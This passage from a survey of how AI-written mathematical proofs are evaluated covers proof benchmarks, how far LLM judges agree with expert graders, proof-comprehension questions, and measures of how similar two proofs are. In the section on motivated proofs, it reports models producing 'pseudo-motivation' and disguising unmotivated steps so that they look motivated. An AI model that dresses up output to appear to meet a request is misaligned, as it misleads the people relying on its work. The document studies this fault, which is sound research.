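ResearchProofBench uses finer checkpoints for longer proofs. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, built it from 51 published results, mostly in optimization, and wrote 331 checkpoints that the systems under test cannot see. The task is to reconstruct a proof from the statement and the abstracts of earlier papers. In each task the weights of the checkpoints add up to 100, and the score is

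task score = max(0, sum of checkpoint points − sum of deductions).

An LLM judge grades each checkpoint from 0 to 4. A checkpoint loses credit if it relies on an earlier step that the proof has not established. Gaps outside the checkpoints also lead to deductions. The judge separately decides whether the submission proves the whole theorem.

PACE, the paper's own system, averaged 75 points but completely proved only 20 of the 51 results. A system called QED averaged 62 points and completed nine proofs, while a single direct prompt to the same underlying model averaged 59 and completed eleven. The two-proof difference may be chance, but ranking systems by partial credit can give a different order from ranking them by complete proofs. A mathematician who can finish the argument can use a partial proof, but someone who wants to cite the theorem needs a complete one. With unrestricted web access,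 PACE completed 29 proofs, though it could then find some of the published solutions.

### LLM judges

LLM judges make it affordable to grade thousands of proofs, but testers have to find out how often the judges are wrong. For *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 272 proof problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs, about 45 minutes on each, and seven LLM judges graded the same proofs. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and 0.9 or higher was a pass.

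The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including three quarters of those the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' overall rate, with 72.2%, but only because its errors partly cancelled out. For every 1,000 proofs, it rejected about 83 of the 677 the experts had passed (12.3%) and accepted about 128 of the 323 they had failed (39.6%). It therefore passed 722 proofs in total, but 211 of its 1,000 verdicts were wrong.

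GPT-5.2 Pro, the most reliable judge overall, still accepted 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. About one in six of the proofs it passed was bad. That share would be higher on harder problems, where fewer proofs are good, even if the judge were just as accurate. If only 300 of 1,000 proofs were good, it would pass about 274 good proofs and 266 bad ones. On problems that most models fail, a pass from such a judge would therefore be weak evidence that a proof is correct.

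The judge's errors also depend on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 lower, probably because it penalized proofs for omitting routine steps that experts are happy to leave out. Testers cannot correct both errors by making the judge uniformly stricter or more lenient.

Each judge graded with two rubrics. The expert rubric allowed standard theorems and steps that are obvious to a specialist, and the course-specific rubric penalized advanced theorems used without proof. The humans had used only the expert rubric, so the scores of a judge that followed the course-specific one should have agreed less with theirs. But the correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the human scores fell only from 0.69 under the expert rubric to 0.67 under the course-specific one. With a judge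 like this, the gap between 3 and 6 points in the example above might largely disappear, whatever the lecturer wanted.

Having a rubric at all makes much more difference. When Ma and colleagues gave the model o3 only the problem and the proof, its scores were off by an average of 1.68 points out of 7 and were 0.92 points too high overall. With a reference solution and a rubric, the average error fell to 0.96 and the overall bias nearly vanished. Their final grader, ProofGrader, combines five such runs, and taking the median reduces the error to 0.93. When ProofGrader chose the best of 16 proofs for each problem, human experts scored its choices 4.14 on average, compared with 4.62 for perfect choices and 2.48 for the choices of a judge limited to "correct" or "incorrect". ProofGrader still gave high scores to some proofs that followed the structure of the rubric but whose central claims were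 false.

Lemmas from new papers often have no rubric. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) uses language models to extract lemmas from the latest preprints and add the definitions needed to understand each one on its own. The pipeline is automatic, so it can supply new problems every week. In the April 2026 edition, three models tried to prove 120 lemmas and then judged one another's proofs. The table shows how many proofs each judge accepted.

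| Author of the proofs | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 | Judge: DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 66% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 31% | 69% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | 52% | 41% |

The same proofs by GPT-5.5 score 41% or 66% depending on the judge, and Peyronnet and colleagues report the strictest judge's figure. Mathematicians have not yet checked the April verdicts. For the first edition, in 2025, they reviewed 44 proofs and confirmed between 67% and 83% of those that the judges had accepted. On the February 2026 lemmas, GPT-5 accepted 30% of its own proofs when it judged them whole, but 15% when every step had to pass. Peyronnet and colleagues think the step-by-step method is too strict, because the judge rejects small imprecisions that a human reader would ignore.

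### Do judges share the errors of the models they grade?

A judge may accept a false step because it would have made the same mistake. In 2023, ChatGPT gave a counterexample that wrongly treated the full square as not compact, and a judge with the same misconception would have accepted it. Schmitt and colleagues found that different models sometimes independently take the same wrong shortcut, which a user can mistake for agreement between experts. Using a judge from another company would not protect against such an error.

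A related worry is that judges favour their own family of models, but the evidence is mixed. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points out of 7 but did not overrate o3's. DeepSeek-R1 also overrated Gemini's proofs, by 0.96 points, so some of the excess may come from Gemini's persuasive writing. As a judge, o3 slightly underrated its own proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favouritism after controlling for the quality of the proofs and each judge's general strictness.

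That finding does not answer the objection about shared errors. If all the models have the same misconception, every judge will overrate every model's proofs, and a comparison between families will show no difference. A direct test would have each judge solve the problems too, then check whether the judge accepts a false step more often when its own solution contains that step.

Peyronnet and colleagues reply that checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. When reading a proof, a model may well notice a false step that it would have missed while writing. But GPT-5.2 Pro's 38% shows that this advantage had clear limits on university-level problems.

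A more convincing reply is that a judge can use a reference proof instead of relying on its own knowledge. A reference proof that A + B is compact is evidence against any claimed counterexample, even a plausible one. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, reference material helped most with the weakest proofs, which o3 overrated by 1.7 points without it. However, open problems, where a judge would be most useful, have no reference proof.

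Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Running one judge repeatedly, as in ProofGrader, reduces random variation but doesn't correct errors the judge makes consistently.

Testers can also compare the judge with experts on a sample of the proofs it will have to grade. Miao and colleagues did this for six open problems in optimization. GPT-6 Astra and human reviewers each scored 18 submissions by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on a scale from 0 to 7. The two scores were identical for 13 submissions and one point apart for the other five. Agreement was weaker for five reduced versions of PACE tested on one of these problems. Astra scored four of them higher than the human reviewers did, by as much as two points.

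## Questions about a proof: method, strength and structure

Someone who asks whether a proof needs the axiom of choice usually has a correct proof already. Proof-specific questions concern how a proof works and how much it establishes beyond the truth of its statement. Besides the three kinds that Frieder and colleagues list, on effectiveness, alternative strategies and elementary versus advanced methods, mathematicians often want to know where a proof uses each hypothesis. Most such items have to include the proof itself. For the running example, it could be the earlier proof through A × B, with its lines numbered:

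1. A × B is compact, because A and B are compact.
2. Addition is a continuous map from A × B onto A + B.
3. Continuous maps send compact sets to compact sets, so A + B is compact.

### Effective proofs

A proof that something exists is effective if it produces the object, or at least an algorithm or a bound for finding it. For example, there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational. A well-known proof has two cases. If √2^√2 is rational, then a = b = √2 works. If it is irrational, then a = √2^√2 and b = √2 work, because a^b = √2² = 2. This proof gives two candidate pairs but doesn't settle which one is right. Another proof gives a specific pair, a = √2 and b = log₂ 9, which are both irrational and satisfy a^b = 3.

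The reference answer for the log₂ 9 proof is the pair of numbers, which a program can check. For the √2^√2 proof, the reference answer is "not effective" plus the step where the argument splits into two cases without determining which one holds.

Some proofs are harder to classify. Furstenberg's 1955 proof that there are infinitely many primes defines a topology on the integers and derives a contradiction from the assumption that a finite list contains every prime. No new prime appears in it. But Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, wrote the proof as a program that takes a finite list of primes and returns a prime missing from it. On all 1,024 subsets of the first ten primes, the program returned the same prime as Euclid's proof, the smallest prime factor of 1 plus the product of the list. For 2, 3, 5 and 7, both give 211.

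This agreement depends on how the programmer implements one lemma, which provides arbitrarily large elements of a certain set. When Nikolaou took the second suitable element instead of the first, the output for the list 2, 3 changed from 7 to 13. An item whose reference answer is simply "not effective" could therefore penalize a well-informed response. The item's author would have to specify what counts as extracting a witness.

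No published dataset seems to include direct questions about whether a given proof is effective. Frieder and colleagues believed in 2024 that their GHOSTS was the only natural-language dataset to cover proof-specific questions as well as curriculum, explanation and retrieval questions, but they describe its tasks as problem-solving, theorem-proving and retrieval. The closest match is *ComBench* (2026), a test of olympiad-level combinatorics in which some items require both a proof and an explicit construction. These items test whether a model can produce an object, but not whether it can tell that someone else's proof provides one.

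In October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation, verified in Lean, of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Nikolaou points out that whether a refutation yields a faster algorithm depends on whether its proof is constructive.

### Axioms in the proof and axioms the theorem needs

The three-line proof that A + B is compact does not mention the axiom of choice, but line 1 relies on the compactness of A × B, and the proof of that might use it. Suppose a collection of open sets covers A × B. A common argument is to pick, for each point of A, a neighbourhood U such that finitely many sets from the collection cover U × B. If A is infinite, this requires infinitely many picks and so uses the axiom. Taking all such neighbourhoods at once avoids this. They cover A, so finitely many of them suffice, and only finitely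 many picks remain. The product of two compact spaces can therefore be proved compact without the axiom of choice, and so can A + B.

As written, the earlier proof with nets does use the axiom of choice, when it writes each point of the net as a sum aᵢ + bᵢ. A point of A + B can come from many pairs, so this step picks one pair for each of possibly infinitely many points. A more careful version avoids the choice by keeping all the pairs. The answer to "Does this proof use choice?" is therefore "yes" for the text, although the argument can do without the axiom. An item has to make clear whether the question is about the text, the argument or the theorem.

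A proof that avoids an axiom shows that the theorem does not need it. Showing that a theorem does need an axiom is the subject of reverse mathematics, a programme that Harvey Friedman founded in 1975. As *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) explains, the mathematician adds the theorem to a weak set of axioms and tries to derive the stronger axiom. The same idea shows that the axiom of choice is necessary to prove that every product of compact spaces is compact, because the axiom follows from that theorem. The reference answer to whether a theorem needs an axiom is therefore either a proof that avoids the axiom or a derivation of the axiom from the theorem.

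The Lean command that exposes missing proofs also lists every axiom that a theorem's recorded proof relies on, directly or through other results. This could provide automatic reference answers about that proof, but the theorem may have another proof that avoids some of those axioms. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings*, found that 171,522 of Mathlib's 471,260 declarations, or 36%, depend on the axiom of choice as recorded. Mendoza-Smith further examined 31,144 theorems whose recorded proofs depend on choice, and only 30 invoked it directly. The rest depended on it through other results, in some cases nine or more steps away.

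In Nikolaou's experiments, Lean's list of axioms was uninformative because all nineteen proofs depended on choice and Lean's two other standard axioms. Even an induction proof of the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers did, because Mathlib's tactics and basic lemmas use these axioms throughout. The list can therefore show that a theorem doesn't need choice, but not that it does.

### Elementary and advanced proofs

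An elementary proof can be difficult. In number theory, for example, "elementary" usually means that a proof avoids complex analysis, and such proofs can be very intricate. An item should therefore name the tools that count as advanced, and its reference answer can list the main results the proof relies on.

Counting the results that a proof cites misses those it depends on indirectly. One of Nikolaou's Lean proofs that there are infinitely many primes takes two lines and cites the theorem that the sum of 1/p over all primes p is infinite. It depends on 16,247 items from Mathlib, compared with 5,435 for Euclid's proof. Those items include the infinitude of primes itself, which Mathlib's proof about the sum uses in a technical lemma. This isn't circular, because Mathlib proves the infinitude of primes separately by Euclid's method, but it means that the two-line proof is not an independent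 one.

Furstenberg's proof causes the opposite problem. Nikolaou's Lean version builds its topology from scratch, so it cites nothing from Mathlib's topology section. A program that classified proofs by the areas they cite would miss the use of topology, which is this proof's most distinctive feature.

### Hypotheses and reading comprehension

Questions about where a proof uses a hypothesis are easier to grade. In *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof*, Bickerton and Sangwin (2020) number the lines of a proof so that the reference answer can be a line number. They gave first-year students an eight-line proof that a bounded increasing sequence converges. Of the 344 responses, 303 correctly located the use of "increasing", but only 243 found the line that uses the completeness axiom, which guarantees a least upper bound. The most common wrong choice was the line before, which mentions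 an upper bound but doesn't need the axiom.

In the proof about A + B, line 1 uses the compactness of A and B, and line 2 uses the continuity of addition. A less obvious question is where the proof uses the continuity of scaling, which is also part of the definition of a topological vector space. The proof never uses it, so the theorem holds in any group with a continuous operation.

Teachers have a broader framework for such questions. *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) divides the understanding of a proof into seven parts. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (van Bommel, 2018) summarizes them. Three are local, concerning particular terms and steps, and four concern the proof as a whole. The table has a question for each part, starting with the local ones.

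| Part of the model | Question about the three-line proof | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What are the elements of A × B? | Pairs (a, b) with a in A and b in B |
| Logical structure | Is the proof direct or by contradiction? | Direct |
| Justification of claims | Why is addition continuous? | The definition of a topological vector space requires it |
| High-level ideas | Summarize the proof in a sentence. | A + B is a continuous image of a compact set |
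| Modular structure | Which lines are general facts of topology? | Lines 1 and 3; only line 2 involves addition |
| Transfer to another context | If K is a compact set of scalars, is the set of all products ka, with k in K and a in A, compact? | Yes, by the same proof with scaling in place of addition |
| Application to examples | Follow the proof for the horizontal and vertical segments from −1 to 1. | Addition sends the pair (x, 0), (0, y) to (x, y), so the image is the full square |

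Teachers already use the model. *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a University of Edinburgh blog post, describes multiple-choice questions written with it for a third-year analysis course, on which students scored about 75% on average. A language model is harder to test this way, because it may be able to answer correctly without using the proof.

*GenLimitLib* (2026) shows how often this happens. The researchers had advanced models draft 1,401 multiple-choice questions about research papers and a related Lean library. After an audit, they removed 206 questions as incorrect and two as unverifiable. They then gave a model the remaining 1,193 twice, without any supporting material and with the answer options in a different order each time. The model answered about half of them correctly both times. These questions were poor tests of reading, so the researchers discarded them, which left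 608.

### Which other strategies would work?

For questions about method, the natural reference answer is a list of known strategies. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compiled such lists for 80 American competition problems from solutions on the website Art of Problem Solving. They grouped the solutions by decisive step, which gave 217 strategies in total. They then gave each problem to four models twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a request for several distinct strategies. Two language models matched the responses to the lists, and people resolved the cases where the two disagreed.

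| Model | Accuracy with one solution | Distinct valid strategies | Share of the 217 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 184 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 152 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 151 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 110 | 46% |

The models are similarly accurate but differ widely in how many strategies they find. Asking for several strategies reduced Claude's accuracy to 86.2%. Together the models found 97% of the reference strategies in algebra but only 72% in geometry. Repeating the request helped less each time. On a subset of 20 problems, Gemini had found 39 of 55 reference strategies after three runs.

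Yang and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of the human reference, but the comparison is uneven because it sets one response from one model against the pooled solutions of a whole community. Together, the four models found 175 of the reference strategies and 50 valid ones not on the lists, for a total of 225, slightly more than the community's 217.

The counts also depend on how the coders decide whether two strategies are different. One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One strategy is to arrange all nine cubes and drop the last, which gives 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1260. Another is to count the towers for each possible colour of the unused cube and add the results, 280 + 420 + 560. GPT-5.4 started with all 3⁸ colourings and used inclusion–exclusion to remove those with too many cubes of some colour. The coders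 counted this as the same strategy as the three cases. Many mathematicians would call it a different method, and a finer classification would change every total in the table.

### The distance between two proofs

Nikolaou proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether two proofs are the same with a measure of how far apart they are, and compares nineteen candidate measures. One looks at everything the proofs depend on, directly or through other lemmas. If these sets are X and Y, the distance is

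d(X, Y) = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|,

where the bars denote the number of elements. The similarity is 1 − d, the fraction of all dependencies that the proofs share.

The first test compared Euclid's proof with a rewritten version of it, Goldbach's proof, and Furstenberg's proof. Goldbach's proof uses the numbers 2^(2^i) + 1, no two of which share a prime factor. Nikolaou expected the rewritten version to be the most similar to Euclid's proof, followed by Goldbach's and then Furstenberg's.

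| Similarity to Euclid's proof | Euclid rewritten | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few edits needed to turn one formal proof into the other | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Shared dependencies | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Same missing prime when run on a list | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Counting edits does not distinguish a rewritten proof from a new idea. Measuring shared dependencies puts proofs in the expected order, and did so again in Lean for three theorems and nineteen proofs. But this measure handles citation badly. A proof that merely cites Mathlib's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which is a variant of Euclid's, had a similarity of 0.66 to Euclid's, lower than the 0.88 for Goldbach's proof. The last row of the table measures something different, since Furstenberg's proof uses very different concepts from Euclid's but has the same computational content. Nikolaou therefore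 recommends reporting several measures together.

### Ranking correct proofs

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, compare proofs by style. Their test, ProofRank, contains 382 competition problems with final answers, for which models must write full solutions. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks each answer and whether the argument is complete. Two models then compete only on problems that both solved, on five measures:

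- *Conciseness*: a model shortens each solution as much as possible without changing the argument. The solution with the smaller ratio of original to shortened length wins, and differences of up to 10% count as a tie.
- *Computational ease*: GPT-OSS-120B judges which of two solutions relies less on heavy calculation.
- *Cognitive simplicity*: the same judge decides which argument is easier to follow.
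- *Diversity*: each model solves a problem four times, and GPT-OSS-120B sorts the correct solutions by technique. The score is the entropy −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of the model's solutions that use technique j. It is 0 if all four use the same technique and log 4 ≈ 1.39 if all four differ.
- *Adaptivity*: the model has to solve the problem with a technique taken from a human solution. It succeeds only if the solution is correct and makes real use of the technique.

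The wins and losses determine a rating for each model. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.4% | 72.0% | 60.7% | 47.9% | 29.3% |
| Conciseness | 1944 | 1973 | 165 | 1144 | 1051 |
| Computational ease | 1609 | 1636 | 1027 | 988 | 1414 |
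| Cognitive simplicity | 1256 | 1306 | 1169 | 1266 | 1215 |
| Diversity | 1135 | 1246 | 1287 | 1311 | 1175 |
| Adaptivity | 1619 | 1431 | 1264 | 1049 | 1011 |

The models differ most in conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions. Adaptivity, which requires a correct solution, had a rank correlation of 0.89 with accuracy across the 13 main models, while the other four measures had correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4. These weak correlations are not enough to establish Petrov and colleagues' conclusion that the four measures capture something that accuracy misses. Random ratings would also correlate weakly with accuracy, and with 13 models even a correlation of 0.4 could be due to chance.

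There is better evidence that the measures respond to real differences in style. When Petrov and colleagues asked for shorter, simpler or less computational proofs, nearly every model's rating moved in the requested direction. A strong request for brevity raised the median conciseness rating by 1,114 points but lowered median accuracy by 10.9 percentage points because models left out essential steps.

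### Do these measures match mathematicians' judgements?

A measure can respond to style without matching what mathematicians mean by a short or simple proof. ProofRank's conciseness score measures padding, so a proof that works through forty cases without a wasted word has a ratio near 1, but most mathematicians would call it long. "Easy to follow" depends on the reader, and arguments that are easy for GPT-OSS-120B may not be easy for a student or a specialist. None of the five measures assesses whether a proof explains where its steps come from.

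Petrov and colleagues call their measures proxies and say that adaptivity is the only one for which one direction is always better. An expert may want a compressed argument where a student needs the details. The researchers leave studies of how different readers perceive the proofs to future work.

Nikolaou's measures have a similar gap, since the expected order of similarity is his or her own judgement. Nikolaou has prepared a survey asking mathematicians to rate 51 pairs of proofs from 1 (the same proof) to 7 (completely different), but has no ratings yet. The ratings would show how much mathematicians agree, which limits how well any single measure could match their ratings.

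## Explanations and intuition

Suppose someone asks an assistant why the sum A + B of two compact sets is compact. For a student who has met compact sets only in the plane, a good answer shows that A + B is bounded and contains its edges. A topologist would rather hear that A + B is a continuous image of A × B. Someone who wants a picture can imagine A + B as the region covered by placing a copy of B at every point of A. All three answers are correct, but the student may never have seen A × B, the topologist learns little from the plane, and the picture doesn't show why the region contains its edges. A grader who used only one of them as the reference answer would wrongly mark down the other two.

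Published papers don't supply a standard either. D'Alessandro (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro search 5,000 mathematics preprints for passages about why a result is true rather than whether it is. D'Alessandro estimates that about 3% of the papers contain a clear passage of this kind, or 12% if borderline cases are included. Gemini's first list was far too inclusive, with passages that merely called something "nice" or "instructive". Even after strict filtering, D'Alessandro judged a fifth of the examples weak and three fifths borderline, and noted that experts would disagree about which passages qualify.

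Without a reference answer, testers have to rely on people's opinions, a model's imitation of those opinions, or the effect on a reader.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings on separate scales | Which quality an explanation lacks | Whether a reader who is not an expert understands it |
| Choice between two explanations | Which one is better in a stated respect | Whether either is good enough |
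| LLM judge with a rubric | Roughly what experts would say about thousands of responses, if its scores track theirs | Qualities on which its scores and theirs diverge |
| The reader's performance afterwards | Whether the explanation helped with a particular task | Why it helped, and whether it would help other readers |

### Ratings by experts and by models

An explanation can be clear and correct without giving a reason, so testers rate these qualities separately. Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* for a program that teaches propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". They took 1,050 unfinished proofs from the homework logs of 30 students and had DeepSeek-V3 write a hint for the next step and a short explanation for each proof. An automatic checker accepted 75% of the hints. The share fell from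 87.9% at the easiest training level to 63.2% at the hardest.

Two experts then rated more than 200 of the explanations from 1 to 4 on four scales. An LLM grader applied the same rubric.

| Scale | What it asks about the hint | Experts' average | LLM's average | Correlation between the experts | Correlation of LLM with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does it obey the tutor's rules and fit the proof so far? | 3.90 | 3.81 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
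| Clarity | Is the writing clear and free of needless detail? | 3.09 | 2.92 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Justification | Does it give a reason for the step? | 2.24 | 2.39 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Subgoaling | Does it show how the step will help later, without giving away the solution? | 1.66 | 2.47 | 0.77 | 0.08 |

The subgoaling scale is meant to detect explanations that leave out the plan behind a step. In one proof, the student had to derive "J or K" from several statements, including "I and F" and "H or J". DeepSeek's hint was to derive F from "I and F". Its explanation was that F would help simplify another line and "move closer to the conclusion". This is true, but it omits the plan, which is to use F to rule out H, so that "H or J" leaves only J.

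On this scale, the LLM grader scored explanations 0.81 points higher on average than the experts did, and its scores gave almost no information about which explanations the experts preferred. On the other three scales, its averages were close to the experts' averages, but the correlations were only moderate, so comparing averages alone would have made the grader seem more reliable than it was.

Human raters don't always agree as well as these two did. In *TheoremExplainAgent*, Ku, Chong and colleagues (2025) had language models produce narrated animations that explain theorems. Their test, TheoremExplainBench, covers 240 theorems from mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash score the videos from 0 to 1 on five scales, and the overall score is the geometric mean. To check these scores, Ku and colleagues had 12 science and engineering students rate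 40 of the videos. Agreement among the students ranged from 0.31 to 0.56 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The judges' scores correlated well with the students' ratings for the relevance of the visuals (0.72), but hardly at all for accuracy and depth (0.14) or logical flow (0.16). Noise in the students' ratings can't fully explain this difference, because the students agreed with one another most about logical flow and less about visual relevance.

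This weakens the paper's comparison with human work. Videos by o3-mini scored 0.77 overall, the same as ten human-made videos from YouTube. The human videos scored lower mainly on logical flow (0.70, against 0.89 for o3-mini), one of the scales on which the judge's scores barely track human opinion. The overall scores also leave out failed attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 0.79, but finished only about five of its 240 videos.

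### Motivated proofs

A reader can check every line of a proof and still wonder how anyone thought of it. Frieder and colleagues call a proof motivated if it makes clear where each step comes from, an idea they trace to a 1949 article by the mathematician George Pólya. In *Motivated Proofs*, Morris reads Pólya as asking that readers can see that each step is correct and how it advances the argument. Morris adds the requirement that they can also see where the step comes from.

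Frieder and colleagues illustrate the difference with Cantor's theorem. Let f be a function that assigns to each element x of a set X a subset f(x) of X. The theorem is that f always misses at least one subset. An unmotivated proof simply names one:

D = {x in X : x is not in f(x)}.

If D were f(y) for some y, then y would be in D exactly when y is not in f(y). But f(y) is D, so this is a contradiction. This completes the proof without explaining where D came from. Gowers (2022), in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, calls such a step a rabbit out of a hat. Gowers considers it a clear case when a proof introduces an object that is not in any sense present in the problem at that point.

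The motivated proof treats the missing subset as an unknown, like x in an equation. Any subset consists of the elements with some property P, so we need a P for which the subset differs from f(y) for every y. Two sets differ if some element belongs to exactly one of them. The obvious element to try is y itself, since few others are available. It works if y is in f(y) and lacks property P, or if y is not in f(y) and has property P. Defining P(y) as "y is not in f(y)" covers both cases. This gives the same set D, but the reader has now seen how to find it and can try the same approach elsewhere.

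In 2024, Frieder and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.2-90B for motivated proofs of five elementary results, including Cantor's theorem. Each prompt contained a definition and motivated proofs of the other four results. If a model's proof had an unmotivated step, the researchers pointed it out and allowed one correction.

The models often produced what Frieder and colleagues call pseudo-motivation, a passage that appears to motivate the construction that follows but doesn't. For Cantor's theorem, o1-preview wrote "An important question arises" and asked whether x belongs to f(x). That question is the key idea of the proof, but the response gave no reason for asking it. Llama reached its set through two contradictory claims. Adding unmotivated proofs to the prompt as examples of what to avoid improved the results slightly, but the models also disguised unmotivated steps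 more often.

The researchers then used the same models as judges. The machine-written unmotivated proofs in this test were failed attempts at motivated ones.

| Task | o1-preview | Llama 3.2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a motivated proof | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 46 of 48 |
| Reject an unmotivated proof by a person | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 23 of 30 |
| Reject an unmotivated proof by a model | 13 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 16 of 30 |
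| Pick the motivated proof from a pair | 43 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 80 of 96 |

Together the models recognized nearly all the motivated proofs but rejected only 39 of the 60 unmotivated ones. Llama made most of the errors. Frieder and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate motivation with length and a chatty tone, which the failed attempts shared with real motivated proofs.

They conclude that models find it easier to choose between two proofs than to judge one alone. Their numbers support this only for Llama. If motivated and unmotivated proofs count equally, Llama was right 64% of the time on single proofs and 77% on pairs, while o1-preview did worse on pairs, falling from 97% to 90%. Choosing between two proofs also doesn't prevent systematic errors. For one of the five results, Llama picked the wrong proof in all six comparisons that included an unmotivated proof written by a person.

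Each model judged just 18 proofs, repeatedly, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary. Both models are long out of date, so the success rates don't measure how well current models judge proofs. The researchers' advice on method is still useful. They recommend varying the order of the two proofs, because it can affect the choice, and making the unmotivated examples as long and chatty as the motivated ones.

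The judge also needs to know what the tester means by "better". A prompt in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) asks which of two proofs is better and shows the judge the instructions given to the proofs' writer, which include explaining each step carefully and not skipping computations. A judge that applied these instructions as its standard could prefer a long proof whose main idea is never made clear.

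A larger experiment would need many more examples. Gowers (2026), who co-wrote the 2024 paper, is building a database of structured motivated proofs, and in March he demonstrated an early prototype of the platform for collecting them.

### What readers can do afterwards

Expert ratings, forced choices and users' ratings of helpfulness in a dialogue are all opinions about an explanation. A more direct test is to give people the explanation and then a task that requires understanding it. For example, after reading why A + B is compact, they could be asked whether the set of all differences a − b is compact too. A reader who understands how the proof uses the continuity of addition can substitute subtraction, but one who has only memorized the proof may be stuck. Some readers could have done the task without help, so the tester also needs a comparison group that gets a different explanation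 or none.

Neither Tithi and colleagues nor Ku and colleagues measured learning. The logic tutor already has most of what an experiment on learning needs, including a pretest, a training section where students can request hints, and a posttest of six problems without help. But the researchers generated DeepSeek's hints from old logs, so no student used them. They do cite earlier work in which a tutor's hints improved learning. They also cite a study in which beginning programmers found hints with explanations more relevant and easier to interpret, but this is again an opinion rather than a measure of learning.

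Measuring how much an explanation teaches requires many readers. Suppose 70% of readers solve a follow-up problem after one explanation and 60% after another. With 100 readers in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. For a research result in a narrow field, there may not be 200 people who could take part. Language models are poor substitutes for these readers because they may not need the explanation to answer, as with many of the GenLimitLib questions.

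### Who should explain an AI proof?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Within a day, several independently written proof checkers had accepted it, without any journal refereeing, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). The paper asks which of a referee's other jobs are left for people once a machine can certify correctness. Judging whether anyone can learn from the proof is plausibly one of them, since a certificate does little to explain why the theorem is true.

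AI proofs can be hard to learn from because they tend to dwell on routine steps and hurry over difficult ones, as First Proof's referees complained. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, suggests that training is the likely cause, because routine steps recur in the training data and new ones do not. This is plausible but untested, and it can't explain every case. A model may also hurry over a step because it has no proof of it, which is an error in the mathematics as well as in the writing. ChatGPT, for example, cited a theorem that was not in the paper it named.

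First Proof's separate scores for correctness and exposition help distinguish these faults. Only one of ProofCouncil's ten solutions in the third round was wrong, so most of those with negative exposition scores must have been correct. *From Solvers to Research* notes that four others got full marks for exposition.

Boldt argues that mathematicians who publish an AI result should have to write an intuitive explanation of it themselves. They should summarize long calculations in conceptual terms, add figures where they help, and describe the result's significance and its links to other problems. One objection is that other authors face no such rules. Boldt replies that people who report AI results have done much less work, that the rule would protect referees from a flood of quickly made papers, and that the goal of mathematics is human understanding. The last reply would also justify imposing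 the rule on other authors, because by that standard an unexplained proof by a person is just as unsatisfactory.

When a model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, a group of experts explained the proof and its significance in an accompanying article. A short counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared on social media in July without commentary, and other people then tried to explain it with help from language models. Anyone requiring human-written explanations would have to decide how much of that help to allow.

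OpenAI's release of 6 October made the problem much larger. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of its 372 results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so readers cannot see how the ideas arose in most of the others. Specialists can sometimes recognize the ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique, which replaces a manifold with an object from ergodic theory, in the solutions to two very different problems.

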